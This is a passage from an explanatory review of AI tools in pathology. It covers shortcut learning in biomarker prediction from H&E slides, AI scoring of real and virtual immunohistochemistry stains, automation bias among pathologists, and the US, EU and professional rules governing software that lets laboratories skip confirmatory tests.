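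If the nine missed tumours were a random sample of the 150, about two would belong to patients with Lynch syndrome. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer* gives a pooled sensitivity of 0.88 on internal validation sets, which would mean 18 missed tumours in 1,000 patients instead of nine.

### When the software detects a companion of the marker

These programs recognise an appearance that often accompanies dMMR. In a small sample of PANProfiler's results, Bass and colleagues found that its false positives focused on poorly differentiated areas, which are common in dMMR tumours but also occur in others. Fayyaz Minhas's group at the University of Warwick investigated how widespread this problem is. Dawood and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, studied 8,221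 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, following four main steps:

1. They looked for pairs of markers that occur together, or exclude each other, more often than chance would explain.
2. They trained models to predict a marker from the H&E slide and calculated the AUC for all patients.
3. They divided the patients by a second marker, by tumour grade or by the number of mutations, and calculated the AUC within each group. This is a stratified analysis.
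4. They used permutation tests to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Such a test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

The team used two established types of model. CLAM uses attention to combine tiles, and SlideGraph treats the slide as a network of connected regions. A reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to these designs, so the team added models built on the foundation model TITAN. These models, including one trained to predict many markers at once, showed the same pattern.

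In colorectal cancer, the models' AUC for MSI fell substantially when the researchers grouped patients by *BRAF* status, and the AUC for *BRAF* fell when they grouped them by MSI. In breast cancer, one model predicted oestrogen receptor status with an AUC of 0.85 among White patients but only 0.66 among patients with grade 1 tumours.

A lower AUC within a group does not by itself prove that a model relies on a shortcut. Tumours of the same grade look more alike, so any reader finds them harder to separate. If the marker causes poor differentiation, grouping by grade also removes some of the marker's real effect on the tissue from the comparison.

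The endometrial results are harder to explain away. A model for predicting mutations in the gene *TP53* had an AUC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in The Cancer Genome Atlas, but only 0.36, which is worse than guessing, among high-grade tumours from another collection. *TP53* mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in the first collection but less common in the second. The model had apparently learned an association from the first collection that did not hold in the second.

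This also limits what a test at an outside hospital can prove, because a model that relies on the association will pass if the same markers occur together there. Dawood and colleagues therefore want developers to report results within groups and compare their models with simple alternatives. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) notes that the pathologist's grade alone was sometimes nearly as accurate as the AI. Kim Branson, a co-author of the study, compares predicting *BRAF* from MSI to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas.

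### A *BRAF* test that only sees MSI

Suppose software detects MSI perfectly but has no other information about *BRAF* status. Using MSI as a shortcut, it reports a *BRAF* mutation in every MSI tumour and in no others.

| | *BRAF* mutated | *BRAF* not mutated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI tumours, all reported as mutated | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Other tumours, all reported as not mutated | 50 | 800 | 850 |

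The software is right for 860 of 1,000 patients, and its AUC is 0.72. But it gives every patient in the same row the same answer, so its AUC within each row is 0.5. It misses all 50 mutations in tumours without MSI.

The mistakes would matter for treatment, because tumours with *BRAF* mutations and tumours with MSI are treated with different drugs. They would also make Lynch syndrome harder to detect, because doctors take a *BRAF* mutation in an MSI tumour as evidence that the mismatch repair defect is acquired rather than inherited. This software would report the mutation in every MSI tumour, including those of patients with Lynch syndrome, so all of these patients might not be offered genetic testing.

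Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, trained one model to predict many genetic changes at once and tested it on 645 patients from two other groups. Its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for *BRAF*. Among patients without MSI, however, AUCs for the mutations studied were only about 0.60–0.70. The model had learned something about individual mutations, but not enough to replace testing for them.

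Leaving MSI out of the training targets hardly changed the *BRAF* results. Even without MSI labels, the model could still detect the typical MSI appearance on the slides and link it to *BRAF*.

High overall accuracy therefore does not show that a prediction can replace the assay. Developers need to show that the prediction still works in patients whose tumours have the marker without the features that usually accompany it, and in patients whose tumours have those features without the marker. For a test that determines treatment, Dawood and colleagues also want prospective studies at several hospitals showing accuracy comparable to the molecular test's.

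### Whether a correlated feature can rule a marker out

Gustav and colleagues interpret the evidence differently. They describe the typical MSI appearance as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder" and think their approach could be used for low-cost screening before laboratory tests. Jakob Nikolas Kather, the study's senior researcher, is also an author of the MSIntuit and PANProfiler papers. Dawood and colleagues also accept these models for triage, with confirmatory testing as needed.

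The argument has some force, because a screening test does not have to identify the cause of the features it detects. If the software flags a poorly differentiated tumour without dMMR, the laboratory runs the stains and corrects the mistake. The danger comes from tumours that have dMMR but not the expected appearance, because the software clears them and nobody checks. A correlated feature can rule out a marker only if nearly every tumour with the marker has that feature.

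The *BRAF* example fails this test. When the software reports no mutation, it is right 94% of the time, but reporting no mutation for every patient would be right 89% of the time. The software misses 50 of the 110 mutations. If only 5% of patients had MSI, as in metastatic disease, and the proportions within each row did not change, the same software's sensitivity would fall from 55% to about 26%.

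Predicting MSI itself is much more promising, since most dMMR tumours have the typical appearance. Feng and colleagues' results show where this approach fails.

| Tumours | Number | With dMMR | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,236 | 111 | 94.6% | 90.7% |
| Right side of the colon | 518 | 70 | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Rectum | 969 | 13 | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Moderately differentiated | 1,273 | 45 | 91.1% | 92.5% |
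| Poorly differentiated | 177 | 17 | 94.1% | 78.1% |
| Mucinous | 72 | 9 | 88.9% | 61.9% |

The software raised false alarms most often in tumours that were mucinous, poorly differentiated or on the right side of the colon, all typical features of dMMR. Mucus also caused false alarms with MSIntuit. When a tumour had several slides, choosing the one with the least mucus instead of the most raised specificity by 15 percentage points. In a rule-out test, these false alarms only reduce the number of confirmatory tests avoided.

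The result for rectal cancer is more worrying. Deepath-MSI missed three of 13 dMMR tumours, which was half of all its misses. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 95%. The NPV was still 99.7%, but this is little reassurance because 98.7% of rectal cancers in the study did not have dMMR.

Laboratories could run the standard test on every rectal cancer, whatever the software's result. In Feng and colleagues' patients, this would have found the three missed tumours but required about 900 more tests. The share of tests avoided would have fallen from 86% to about 45%, close to the share MSIntuit avoids.

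Setting the threshold on local cases offers only partial protection. If a tool misses one of 30 dMMR tumours, as in MSIntuit's calibration, its true miss rate could be as high as about 15%. Saillard and colleagues could check their threshold on more than 80 further dMMR tumours, but a hospital installing the software may have only 30 in total. Those 30 are also unlikely to include many rectal cancers or tumours with isolated MSH6 loss.

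Measuring sensitivity in each of these groups takes far more patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 95% to within five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 73 dMMR rectal cancers. At the dMMR rate seen in Shanghai, finding that many would take about 5,500 consecutive rectal cancers, so several hospitals would probably need to pool their cases.

These programs also need separate testing on biopsies. The MSIntuit and Deepath-MSI studies used only surgical specimens, and the PANProfiler study used mostly surgical ones. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier program whose AUC was 0.96 on surgical specimens but 0.78 on biopsies. A patient who might have immunotherapy before surgery needs the result when only biopsy tissue is available.

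## When AI also reads or generates the confirming stain

In most of the workflows described so far, software reads the H&E slide and a pathologist reads the stain that checks its result. Software can now do the second step too. Some programs read a real antibody stain, so the laboratory still measures a protein but may no longer have a person who would notice that the stain had failed. Others compute a "virtual" stain from the H&E slide. This image looks like IHC, but it adds no new measurement because no antibody has been applied.

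### iSight and the reading of real stains

Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *iSight*, describe software that scores IHC for a wide range of proteins. They trained it on about 10.5 million images from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection covering more than 17,200 proteins, 45 normal tissues and 20 cancers. For each image, iSight assigns one of four categories each for the stain's strength, its location in the cell and the share of cells stained.

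The team tested iSight on 2,000 other images from the Atlas. Eight pathologists, four of them in their first two years of training, then scored 100 such images, first alone and again after seeing iSight's answers.

| Feature | iSight, 2,000 images | iSight, 100 images | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with iSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 85.5% | 79% | 68% | 70% |
| Intensity | 76.6% | 70% | 57% | 60% |
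| Quantity | 75.7% | 68% | 52% | 56% |

The reference answers were the Atlas's labels. Unlike the pathologists, iSight had learned from these labels, so some of its lead may come from having learned the Atlas's way of scoring. The team also split the collection at random by image, so test images may share patients and antibodies with the training set. Most errors were small, and on the larger set iSight was within one category of the right intensity 96.6% of the time. An error of one category can still decide a patient's treatment, as the HER2 example below shows.

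The team tested robustness by masking parts of the images and adding pixel noise, which barely affected accuracy. Neither change imitates weak staining, the most common kind of failure in NordiQC's records. "Negative" is one of iSight's ordinary answers, so it would probably call a failed stain negative unless someone checked that the normal cells had stained.

### What the kappa figures mean

Leiby and colleagues report that agreement between pathologists rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on the Atlas images, and from 0.74 to 0.76 on 100 images from Stanford. They call these figures Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two readers agree beyond chance:

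κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often they use each category. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists scoring HER2 stains without AI agreed on 71.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.46. This implies that they would have agreed on about 47% of cases by chance, because (0.714 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.46.

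The iSight figures may not be kappas. The paper's methods section describes a simpler calculation, the share of pairs of pathologists who chose the same label. If the team used that calculation, 0.63 means 63% agreement. If chance agreement were 35%, for instance, kappa would have risen from 0.43 to 0.54.

Agreement rose by either measure, but it rises whenever readers move towards the same suggestion, even if the suggestion is wrong. The Stanford images had no reference labels, so the increase there does not show that the readings became more accurate.

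### Whether readers can tell good advice from bad

Pathologists who review the software's reading of a stain are a useful safeguard only if they reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Leiby and colleagues do not report how many of the answers pathologists adopted were wrong, but their other figures allow a rough check.

The eight pathologists made 800 readings of stain location. They disagreed with iSight in 216 and switched to its answer in 74. iSight was right in about 88 more readings than they initially were, and that difference must come entirely from the 216 disagreements. Accepting its answer in a random 74 of these would have gained them about 30 correct readings, but they gained only about 16. Over all three features, random acceptance would have gained about 86 correct readings, and the pathologists gained about 72. The published accuracies are rounded, so this gap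 may not be real, but there is no sign that the pathologists could tell when iSight's advice was right.

*Stuck on Suggestions* measured the harm from wrong AI advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 H&E images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. The rate of automation bias, in which experts replaced a correct first estimate because of wrong advice, was 7%. On average, the AI's number influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Experienced readers relied on the AI less. The task did not involve IHC, but the findings are relevant to confirming tests because laboratories use this percentage to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour to sequence.

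Studies of stain-reading software often cannot detect such harm. In *Improving the accuracy of reporting Ki-67 IHC by using an AI tool*, three pathologists accepted the software's count of dividing cells in 93.5% of 440 areas. They rejected it mostly where it had counted debris as positive cells. One pathologist lowered a score from 65% to 7.5% after seeing the software's result, and the study treats the difference as an error in the first score. That may be right, but only an independent count could show whether using the software had corrected an error or introduced one.

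### HER2: a mistake that cancels its own check

About 15–20% of breast cancers have too much HER2 protein or extra copies of its gene, according to *Deep learning based automated HER2 score prediction using immunohistochemistry histopathological images*. Drugs that target HER2 have greatly improved survival for these patients. On the HER2 stain, a score of 0 or 1+ is negative, 3+ is positive, and 2+ is equivocal and leads to FISH.

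*HER2-Low Breast Cancer* explains how commercial software scores the stain. The software finds the invasive cells, classifies each one by how strongly and completely the stain surrounds it, and converts the percentage of cells in each class into a score from 0 to 3+.

In this sequence, the stain's score determines whether the laboratory runs FISH. If software scores a 2+ tumour as 1+, the laboratory reports it as negative, and a patient whose tumour has extra gene copies may miss an effective drug. If software scores it as 3+, a patient whose tumour lacks extra copies may receive that drug unnecessarily. In both cases, the laboratory skips FISH, which would have revealed the error.

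With AI help, the two pathologists in Solass and colleagues' study agreed perfectly on HER2 (kappa 1.00), and three medical students' kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.78. But the software's category differed from the original clinical report in 7 of 49 cases. Nobody re-examined those reports, and not every 2+ tumour had FISH, so it is unclear which was right. The pathologists may have agreed only because they both accepted the software's answer, which the team acknowledges it cannot rule out. Some team members work for Indica Labs, which makes the software.

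Human scoring is also an imperfect standard. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status* gives a pooled concordance of 93% for AI. It cites one study in which agreement on the four scores among pathologists at 15 institutions was 28.8%, and another in which agreement was 94.2%. A laboratory whose pathologists often disagree could therefore benefit from software that applies the scoring rules consistently, if FISH results from its own patients confirm the software's scores.

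### Skipping FISH when the H&E score is high

In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present BRAVE, a model that predicts HER2 status from the H&E slide of a biopsy. They suggest that confident positive predictions could reduce the need for FISH. They developed BRAVE by training Virchow2 further on 57,271 breast slides. They counted a tumour as HER2-positive if its HER2 stain was 3+, or 2+ with a positive FISH result.

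The team set two thresholds on earlier cases and kept them fixed for a silent trial.

| BRAVE score | Earlier test cases (267) | Silent trial (112) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.016, predicted negative | 10.1% of cases, NPV 1.000 | 20.5% of cases, NPV 0.957 |
| Above 0.986, predicted positive | 4.1% of cases, PPV 0.909 | 6.3% of cases, PPV 1.000 |

In the trial, 23 tumours scored below the low threshold, and one of them was HER2-positive. Only seven scored above the high threshold. All seven were positive, but with so few cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 35%.

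The PPV also covers the wrong patients for this purpose. A 3+ tumour does not need FISH, so BRAVE can save a FISH test only when the stain is 2+. The triage results combine 2+ and 3+ tumours, so the number of tests saved could be anything from none to seven. HER2 status is also hardest to settle in 2+ tumours, so a PPV measured in all patients may not hold for them.

A proper test would be to run FISH on every 2+ tumour with a high BRAVE score. If 100 such tumours all proved positive, the error rate would probably be below 3%. In Solass and colleagues' series, a fifth of the tumours were 2+. If those tumours score above 0.986 as often as others do, finding 100 would mean examining about 8,000 breast cancers. Xu and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that "morphology alone can replace established ancillary testing".

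### How software draws a virtual stain

To train a virtual stainer, developers collect pairs of images, one of an H&E section and one of tissue from the same sample stained with the antibody. A network called a generator learns to turn the first into the second. In a common design, another network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that this network classifies as real. Newer systems use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the H&E image. Once trained, the software needs only the H&E image to generate the stained one.

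Generating a stain with AI is appealing when tissue is scarce. In *UNIStainNet*, Saurav, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as "preliminary molecular insight" with less need to cut further sections.

Validation is difficult because paired images often do not line up, as Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Pixels to Pathology*. Many studies therefore measure how realistic the images look, but a realistic image can still show strong staining in a tumour that is HER2-negative. In *HistDiT* (2026), immunologists could not consistently tell virtual HER2 stains from real ones, but the team left HER2 scoring by pathologists to future work.

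Other tests come closer to clinical use. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) compares how well virtual images from several methods support HER2 scoring. It uses the plain H&E image as the lower reference and treats real IHC as the upper limit. *Virtual immunohistochemistry for ER and PR prediction in breast cancer histopathology* covers the two hormone receptors but uses a single dataset.

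### Why a virtual stain cannot confirm the slide

Suppose software reads an H&E slide as HER2-positive, and a virtual stain computed from the same slide also looks positive. The agreement adds no independent evidence, for the following reasons:

1. The tumour's true HER2 status, *T*, may leave some trace in the H&E image, *H*.
2. The virtual stain, *V*, is a calculation from *H*. If the software also adds random noise, that noise has nothing to do with the patient.
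3. Anyone who already has *H* therefore learns nothing more about *T* from *V*. In symbols, P(*T* | *H*, *V*) = P(*T* | *H*).
4. If *H* is misleading, *V* has no other source from which to correct it.

Suppose two patients have identical H&E images, but only one tumour has extra copies of the HER2 gene. A real stain can distinguish the tumours. A virtual stain generated from those images must be the same for both, so it is either wrong for one patient or uninformative for both.

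Training on thousands of real stains helps the generator interpret the slide, but those stains came from other patients. They show the usual HER2 expression in tumours that look like this one. The patients who most need a confirming test are those whose tumours do not follow the usual pattern.

A virtual stain also lacks the built-in control that normal cells provide in real IHC, because a generator can show those cells correctly stained and still be wrong about the tumour.

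### What a virtual stain can still do

The argument above concerns the information in the slide, but readers rarely use all of it. In *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications*, Sengupta, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing an image cannot increase the information it holds about a question. A perfect reader therefore gains nothing from a virtual stain, though it might help a reader who misses some of the information in the original image.

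One study tested virtual staining on microscope images of unstained cancer cells, using networks of different sizes to outline cell nuclei and recognise drug-treated cells. Virtual staining helped small networks and those trained on few images. It did not help large, well-trained networks outline nuclei, and it made them worse at recognising treated cells, perhaps because it removed fine texture.

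Virtual stains may also help pathologists. In *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining*, two pathologists graded precancerous changes of the cervix. Their accuracy was 68.2% with the H&E slide alone and 74.6% with virtual stains added. This supports using virtual stains as a reading aid, although the pathologists were still wrong about a quarter of the time with them.

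A virtual stain is riskier when it looks realistic. Pathologists have learned to rely heavily on positive antibody stains, and they may rely too heavily on a virtual stain that looks the same. A clear label on the image would help, as would a rule against reporting its result as IHC.

### When two automated steps count as separate evidence

Automation alone does not disqualify the second step. The table compares what each possible second step measures after software has read the H&E slide.

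| Second step | New measurement of the tissue | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual stain from the H&E image | None | Features of the slide that the first reader overlooked |
| Virtual stain from an image of unstained tissue | How the tissue interacts with light | Possibly features that H&E does not show, but not the protein itself |
| Software reading a real stain | A protein | A tumour whose protein does not fit its appearance |
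| Software reading FISH | Copies of a gene | A tumour whose gene does not fit its appearance or its stain |

AI-generated stains can also be wrong. In *Deep learning-enabled virtual multiplexed immunostaining of label-free tissue for vascular invasion assessment* (2025), virtual stains for ERG, a protein in the cells that line blood vessels, mostly matched the real ones. But in one case, the virtual stain marked only occasional cells where the real stain marked several.

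To count as separate evidence, a result must at least come from a new measurement. If the doubt is about whether the biopsy needle sampled the right place, that measurement must also come from different tissue.

The two programs also need different training labels so that they do not learn the same mistakes, such as one group of pathologists' habit of scoring weak 2+ stains as 1+. Training the stain reader on FISH results would reduce this risk. The programs could also share mistakes if they are built on the same foundation model. Virchow2, on which BRAVE is based, was trained on slides with many kinds of stain, so a developer could use it for both steps.

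Researchers have to check both programs' errors in the same patients. If one program is wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 7%, both could be wrong in anywhere from 0 to 70 of 1,000 patients. Separate validation studies cannot narrow that range. A joint study needs a third test, such as FISH, in every patient, including those for whom the two programs agree.

Xu and colleagues also used BRAVE to question stain results, by flagging biopsies that pathologists had read as negative for the oestrogen receptor. BRAVE predicts this receptor fairly well from H&E, with an average AUC of 0.83 at outside hospitals. Of about 207 negative biopsies, 50 came from tumours that proved positive after surgery. BRAVE flagged 74 biopsies, including 22 of those 50, whereas a random 74 would have included about 18. For Ki-67 in the silent trial, it flagged 13 of 16 negative biopsies and found six of the eight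 missed positives, which is no better than chance.

Many of these errors probably arose because the needle missed the positive part of the tumour. BRAVE analysed tissue from the same biopsy, so it had little chance of detecting those errors.

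## What guidelines and regulators require

A laboratory that wants to skip a stain or a molecular test has to consider several sets of rules. The WHO defines what a pathologist needs before naming a tumour, regulators decide which uses companies may sell software for, and professional bodies advise laboratories on how to check the software. Only the regulators' rules are law, but pathologists and treatment guidelines follow the WHO's definitions and the professional advice.

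### Diagnoses that depend on a test

The WHO tumour classifications divide diagnostic criteria into essential and desirable ones. A tumour must meet the essential criteria to receive the diagnosis. Desirable criteria support the diagnosis but are not required for it.

A matching methylation profile is an essential criterion for diagnosing high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features, the rare brain tumour described earlier. Software might predict that profile correctly from the H&E slide, but even a high-confidence prediction does not meet the criterion, because nobody has measured the methylation.

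A pathologist can diagnose squamous cell carcinoma of the lung from the H&E slide alone if it shows keratin whorls. If the software classifies the tumour as squamous but the pathologist sees no such feature, the case still needs TTF-1 and p40 stains.

These criteria cover only how a tumour is classified, and treatment may require further tests. A pathologist can diagnose a lung adenocarcinoma without knowing its *EGFR* status, but the oncologist needs that result to choose a drug.

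The ISUP advises reserving basal-cell stains in prostate biopsies for small suspicious areas. A laboratory that stains every biopsy would follow this advice more closely if it stopped staining obvious cancers, whether or not it used AI. Blilie and colleagues' proposal departs from this advice because it would leave some small suspicious areas unstained.

### What US regulators allow

The US rule for this kind of software, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires two limiting statements on the label. One describes the software as an adjunct to the pathologist's own reading. The other is an instruction to combine it with a "complete standard of care evaluation" of the slide image. The rule does not list the stains this evaluation includes, so for prostate biopsies a laboratory has to rely on professional advice such as the ISUP's.

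The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, the program that the English hospitals tested, in September 2021. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a regulatory consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, quotes the condition that the output "should not be used as the primary diagnosis". It also sets out the order of work:

1. The pathologist reviews the whole slide and decides on cancer, no cancer or "defer".
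2. The pathologist then switches on the software, which marks the single most suspicious point if it finds one.
3. If the pathologist had not diagnosed cancer and the software marks a point, the pathologist looks again.
4. The pathologist may change "no cancer" to "defer" or "cancer", or "defer" to "cancer", and orders further stains if standard care calls for them.

Every change in the fourth step moves the diagnosis towards cancer. No step in the sequence lets a clear result from the software change a deferred slide to benign, which is how Blilie and colleagues hope to save stains. Paige Prostate could still save a stain by helping a pathologist recognise a cancer that had seemed doubtful.

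This sequence most resembles phase 3 of Articulate Pro, but the reported fall in staining came from phase 4, when pathologists could use the software from the start. American laboratories that follow the authorised sequence may therefore not save as many stains.

The evidence behind the authorisation also concerned detection rather than staining. Sixteen pathologists read 527 slides with and without the software, and their average sensitivity was 7.3 percentage points higher with it. In a separate test, the software alone detected 94.5% of 311 cancer slides, missing 17. According to RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*, the FDA warned of false negatives and false positives and noted that pathologists could use other diagnostic techniques before reaching a decision.

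A later product has a more explicit restriction. In January 2025 the agency cleared Ibex's Galen Second Read, which checks prostate biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. The clearance document, FDA (2025), specifies that laboratories should not use the software's results "to rule out prostatic AdC" (adenocarcinoma). When the software flags a slide, the pathologist can accept the finding, reject it or seek more information, for instance from a stain. Because Galen Second Read runs only after a benign diagnosis, it can lead to an extra stain but cannot reduce the number used before that diagnosis.

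Neither program gives the pathologist a graded score for a slide it does not flag. Galen Second Read provides no further output for these slides, and Paige Prostate only displays a message that the slide is not suspicious. A laboratory therefore could not apply a threshold like Blilie and colleagues' 0.01 to either display, even if the label allowed it.

In July 2025 the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of metastasis and of dying from prostate cancer. The FDA requires a pathologist to diagnose the cancer first, so the software is not used to decide whether cancer is present.

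Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts only seven authorised programs that analyse whole-slide images as of April 2026. Three are the programs just described, and the other four are older systems, from 2004 to 2009, that score real IHC stains. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database includes an eighth, ArteraAI Breast, a prognostic program that the agency cleared in May 2026. None of the eight is authorised to predict a stain or a mutation from an H&E slide in place of the test.

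### A European product that spares the test

The European Union has gone further in at least one case. In April 2026, Waiv, the company that now runs MSIntuit CRC, announced that the program had received a CE mark under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers laboratory tests and the software that interprets samples. The mark allows a company to sell a product for a stated purpose. Waiv says the software "rapidly identifies and rules out non-MSI patients". The software replaces the ancillary test for those patients.

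Owkin, which developed the program, claims that a newer version can rule out up to 70% of patients with stable microsatellites and reduce the testing workload for surgical specimens by 70%. These figures are not quite consistent. If 150 of 1,000 patients have mismatch repair deficiency, ruling out 70% of the other 850 avoids 595 tests, about 60% of the total. A laboratory also needs the new version's miss rate, because a company can rule out more patients by loosening the threshold.

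The permitted use depends on the country. An Owkin press release carried by ACCESS Newswire describes an earlier version as approved for diagnosis in the EU and registered in the UK, but limited to research elsewhere, including the United States.

| Program | Authorisation | What it does | Test it may spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | US, 2021 | Marks a suspicious point after the pathologist's first diagnosis | None specified; further stains follow standard care |
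| Galen Second Read | US, 2025 | Flags suspicious slides in cases first called benign | None; laboratories may not use it to rule out cancer |
| ArteraAI Prostate | US, 2025 | Estimates ten-year risk in diagnosed cancer | None |
| MSIntuit CRC | EU, 2026 | Rules out microsatellite instability | IHC or PCR, for patients it rules out |

### Rules for the tests themselves

In the US, companion diagnostics, which are tests used to decide who gets a particular drug, face stricter rules than software that helps a pathologist find cancer. Two such programs, Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, are in the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, and Galen's maker obtained clearance by showing that Galen was substantially equivalent to Paige Prostate. According to Innolitics, the FDA has required premarket approval, its most demanding route, for most companion diagnostics because their results are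 tied to a specific treatment decision.

Two tests for mismatch repair deficiency went through that route on the same day in August 2025. One is a panel of stains for the four repair proteins, which Innolitics' *MMR IHC Panel pharmDx (Dako Omnis)* lists in the highest risk class. The other is a PCR test for microsatellite instability from the Belgian company Biocartis, described in an FDA summary. Each approval covers a particular machine, so a laboratory that runs the same antibodies on a different staining instrument is not using the approved test.

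In Europe, the panel has class C certification, the second-highest level under the IVDR. Its maker, Agilent, says it helps identify colorectal cancer patients eligible for the immunotherapy drugs nivolumab and ipilimumab. Doctors who relied on PANProfiler's "Unstable" result without a confirming test would be using it for the same purpose. A company seeking US authorisation for that use would probably face the same kind of review as the makers of the stains and the PCR test. Innolitics considers it an open question whether software that predicts biomarkers will fit any existing US product category.

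Even an approved test kit needs local checks. For a new in-house stain, the College of American Pathologists sets a minimum of ten positive and ten negative tissues, but that would be far too few for software that rules patients out of testing. Software that misses none of ten positive cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, and when it cancels a test, there is no test result that could reveal a miss.

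### What professional bodies advise

The Royal College of Pathologists' *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026), a response to a British parliamentary inquiry, calls AI "still a novel and relatively unproven technology in healthcare". The College wants pathologists to oversee the results, hospitals to verify software locally before using it, and both to keep monitoring it afterwards. It supports software that orders extra tests before a pathologist looks at the case, as Chatrian and colleagues proposed for prostate biopsies, but does not suggest that software should cancel tests.

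The College has good reason to insist on local checks. It cites a public register whose compilers found 26 pathology AI products with regulatory approval. Only half had publicly available evidence of clinical validation. Manufacturers had typically funded or written the studies, and only 15% included data from UK patients. The College also complains that pathologists often cannot see the evidence companies submit to regulators.

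Its response describes a national programme in England under which 94% of newly diagnosed colorectal and endometrial cancers now get a test for Lynch syndrome. If a hospital let software like MSIntuit clear four in ten patients with colorectal cancer, the programme would have to decide whether those patients counted as tested.

In a 2026 recommendation statement, the Digital Pathology Association in the United States advises validating the scanner and the algorithm separately, so that a laboratory can tell which one caused a problem. It also recommends setting minimum standards for sample quality, keeping pathologists in charge and using each tool only for its intended purpose. *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026) reports that many hospitals use AI tools without confirming that anyone has validated them for the hospital's scanners.

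Nathan Silberman, the statement's lead author, told Allerton that the amount of evidence should depend on the clinical risk. Software that highlights an area for a pathologist needs different evidence from software that reaches a diagnosis independently. By that principle, software that cancels a confirming test should meet one of the higher standards of evidence, because its mistakes may never be discovered.

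For a new scanner, the association accepts a concordance study, which compares the algorithm's results on both machines, instead of a full revalidation. This is reasonable for many uses, but high overall agreement can mask a serious problem in rule-out software. Suppose the software gives the same result on both scanners for 99% of 1,000 colorectal cancers, 150 of which have mismatch repair deficiency. The ten disagreements could all be deficient tumours that the software detects on the old scanner but wrongly rules out on the new one, which would raise its miss rate by almost seven percentage points. The laboratory should therefore count disagreements separately among tumours that have the defect.

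Laboratories also lack detailed instructions. *A Guide for the Deployment, Validation, and Accreditation of Clinical Digital Pathology*, a 2025 preprint, criticises existing recommendations as too general to show laboratories how to structure and document this work. *The critical role of standards for AI in digital pathology*, based on discussions with specialists from across healthcare, reports a lack of coordinated and adopted standards.

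### The missing threshold

The US regulation sets no confidence level at which a laboratory may omit a stain. It requires companies to test their software on challenging cases and show performance that the FDA finds acceptable, but it sets no minimum sensitivity. In its response, the Royal College calls for verification and monitoring but gives no number for either. MSIntuit comes closest to having a rule because its developers used local cases in their validation study to set a threshold for ruling patients out. That threshold applies to one marker in one cancer and does not establish when a basal-cell stain or an *EGFR* test is unnecessary.

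A laboratory using these documents would have to choose its own acceptable miss rate for any other test, which is partly a value judgement. Missing a minimal grade 1 prostate cancer usually does less harm than missing a treatable lung cancer mutation, so a single confidence level for all tests would make little sense.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

The FDA's documents for Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read leave the final diagnosis to the pathologist, who can order whatever further tests the case needs. If a pathologist decides not to stain a doubtful gland because the software didn't flag it, that decision is part of the pathologist's own diagnosis. A laboratory that used Galen Second Read to rule out cancer would also be going against the product's label, which would make it harder to blame the manufacturer.

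Responsibility for an error is less clear when hospital policy is to leave slides below a certain score unstained. The manufacturer supplied the score, a committee may have chosen the threshold, and the pathologist signed the report without the result that would have revealed the mistake. The pathologist may not have been able to order the stain in time. Courts and employers would have to settle responsibility under local law. The FDA's clearance letter for Galen Second Read states that the agency does not evaluate contract liability warranties, so clearance does not determine how a company and a hospital share the cost of an error.

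US manufacturers must report adverse events related to their devices, but this helps only if someone discovers the error. A patient whose cancer was not stained may return years later with a larger tumour, and possibly no one will connect it with the omitted test unless the original record shows why the laboratory skipped the stain.

The pathology report can at least show what the laboratory did. MSIntuit's "MSS-AI" label shows that software classified the tumour as microsatellite stable, much as "not otherwise specified" on a brain tumour report shows that a molecular result is missing. If the report gave only "microsatellite stable", an oncologist considering immunotherapy two years later would have no reason to request a confirmatory test.
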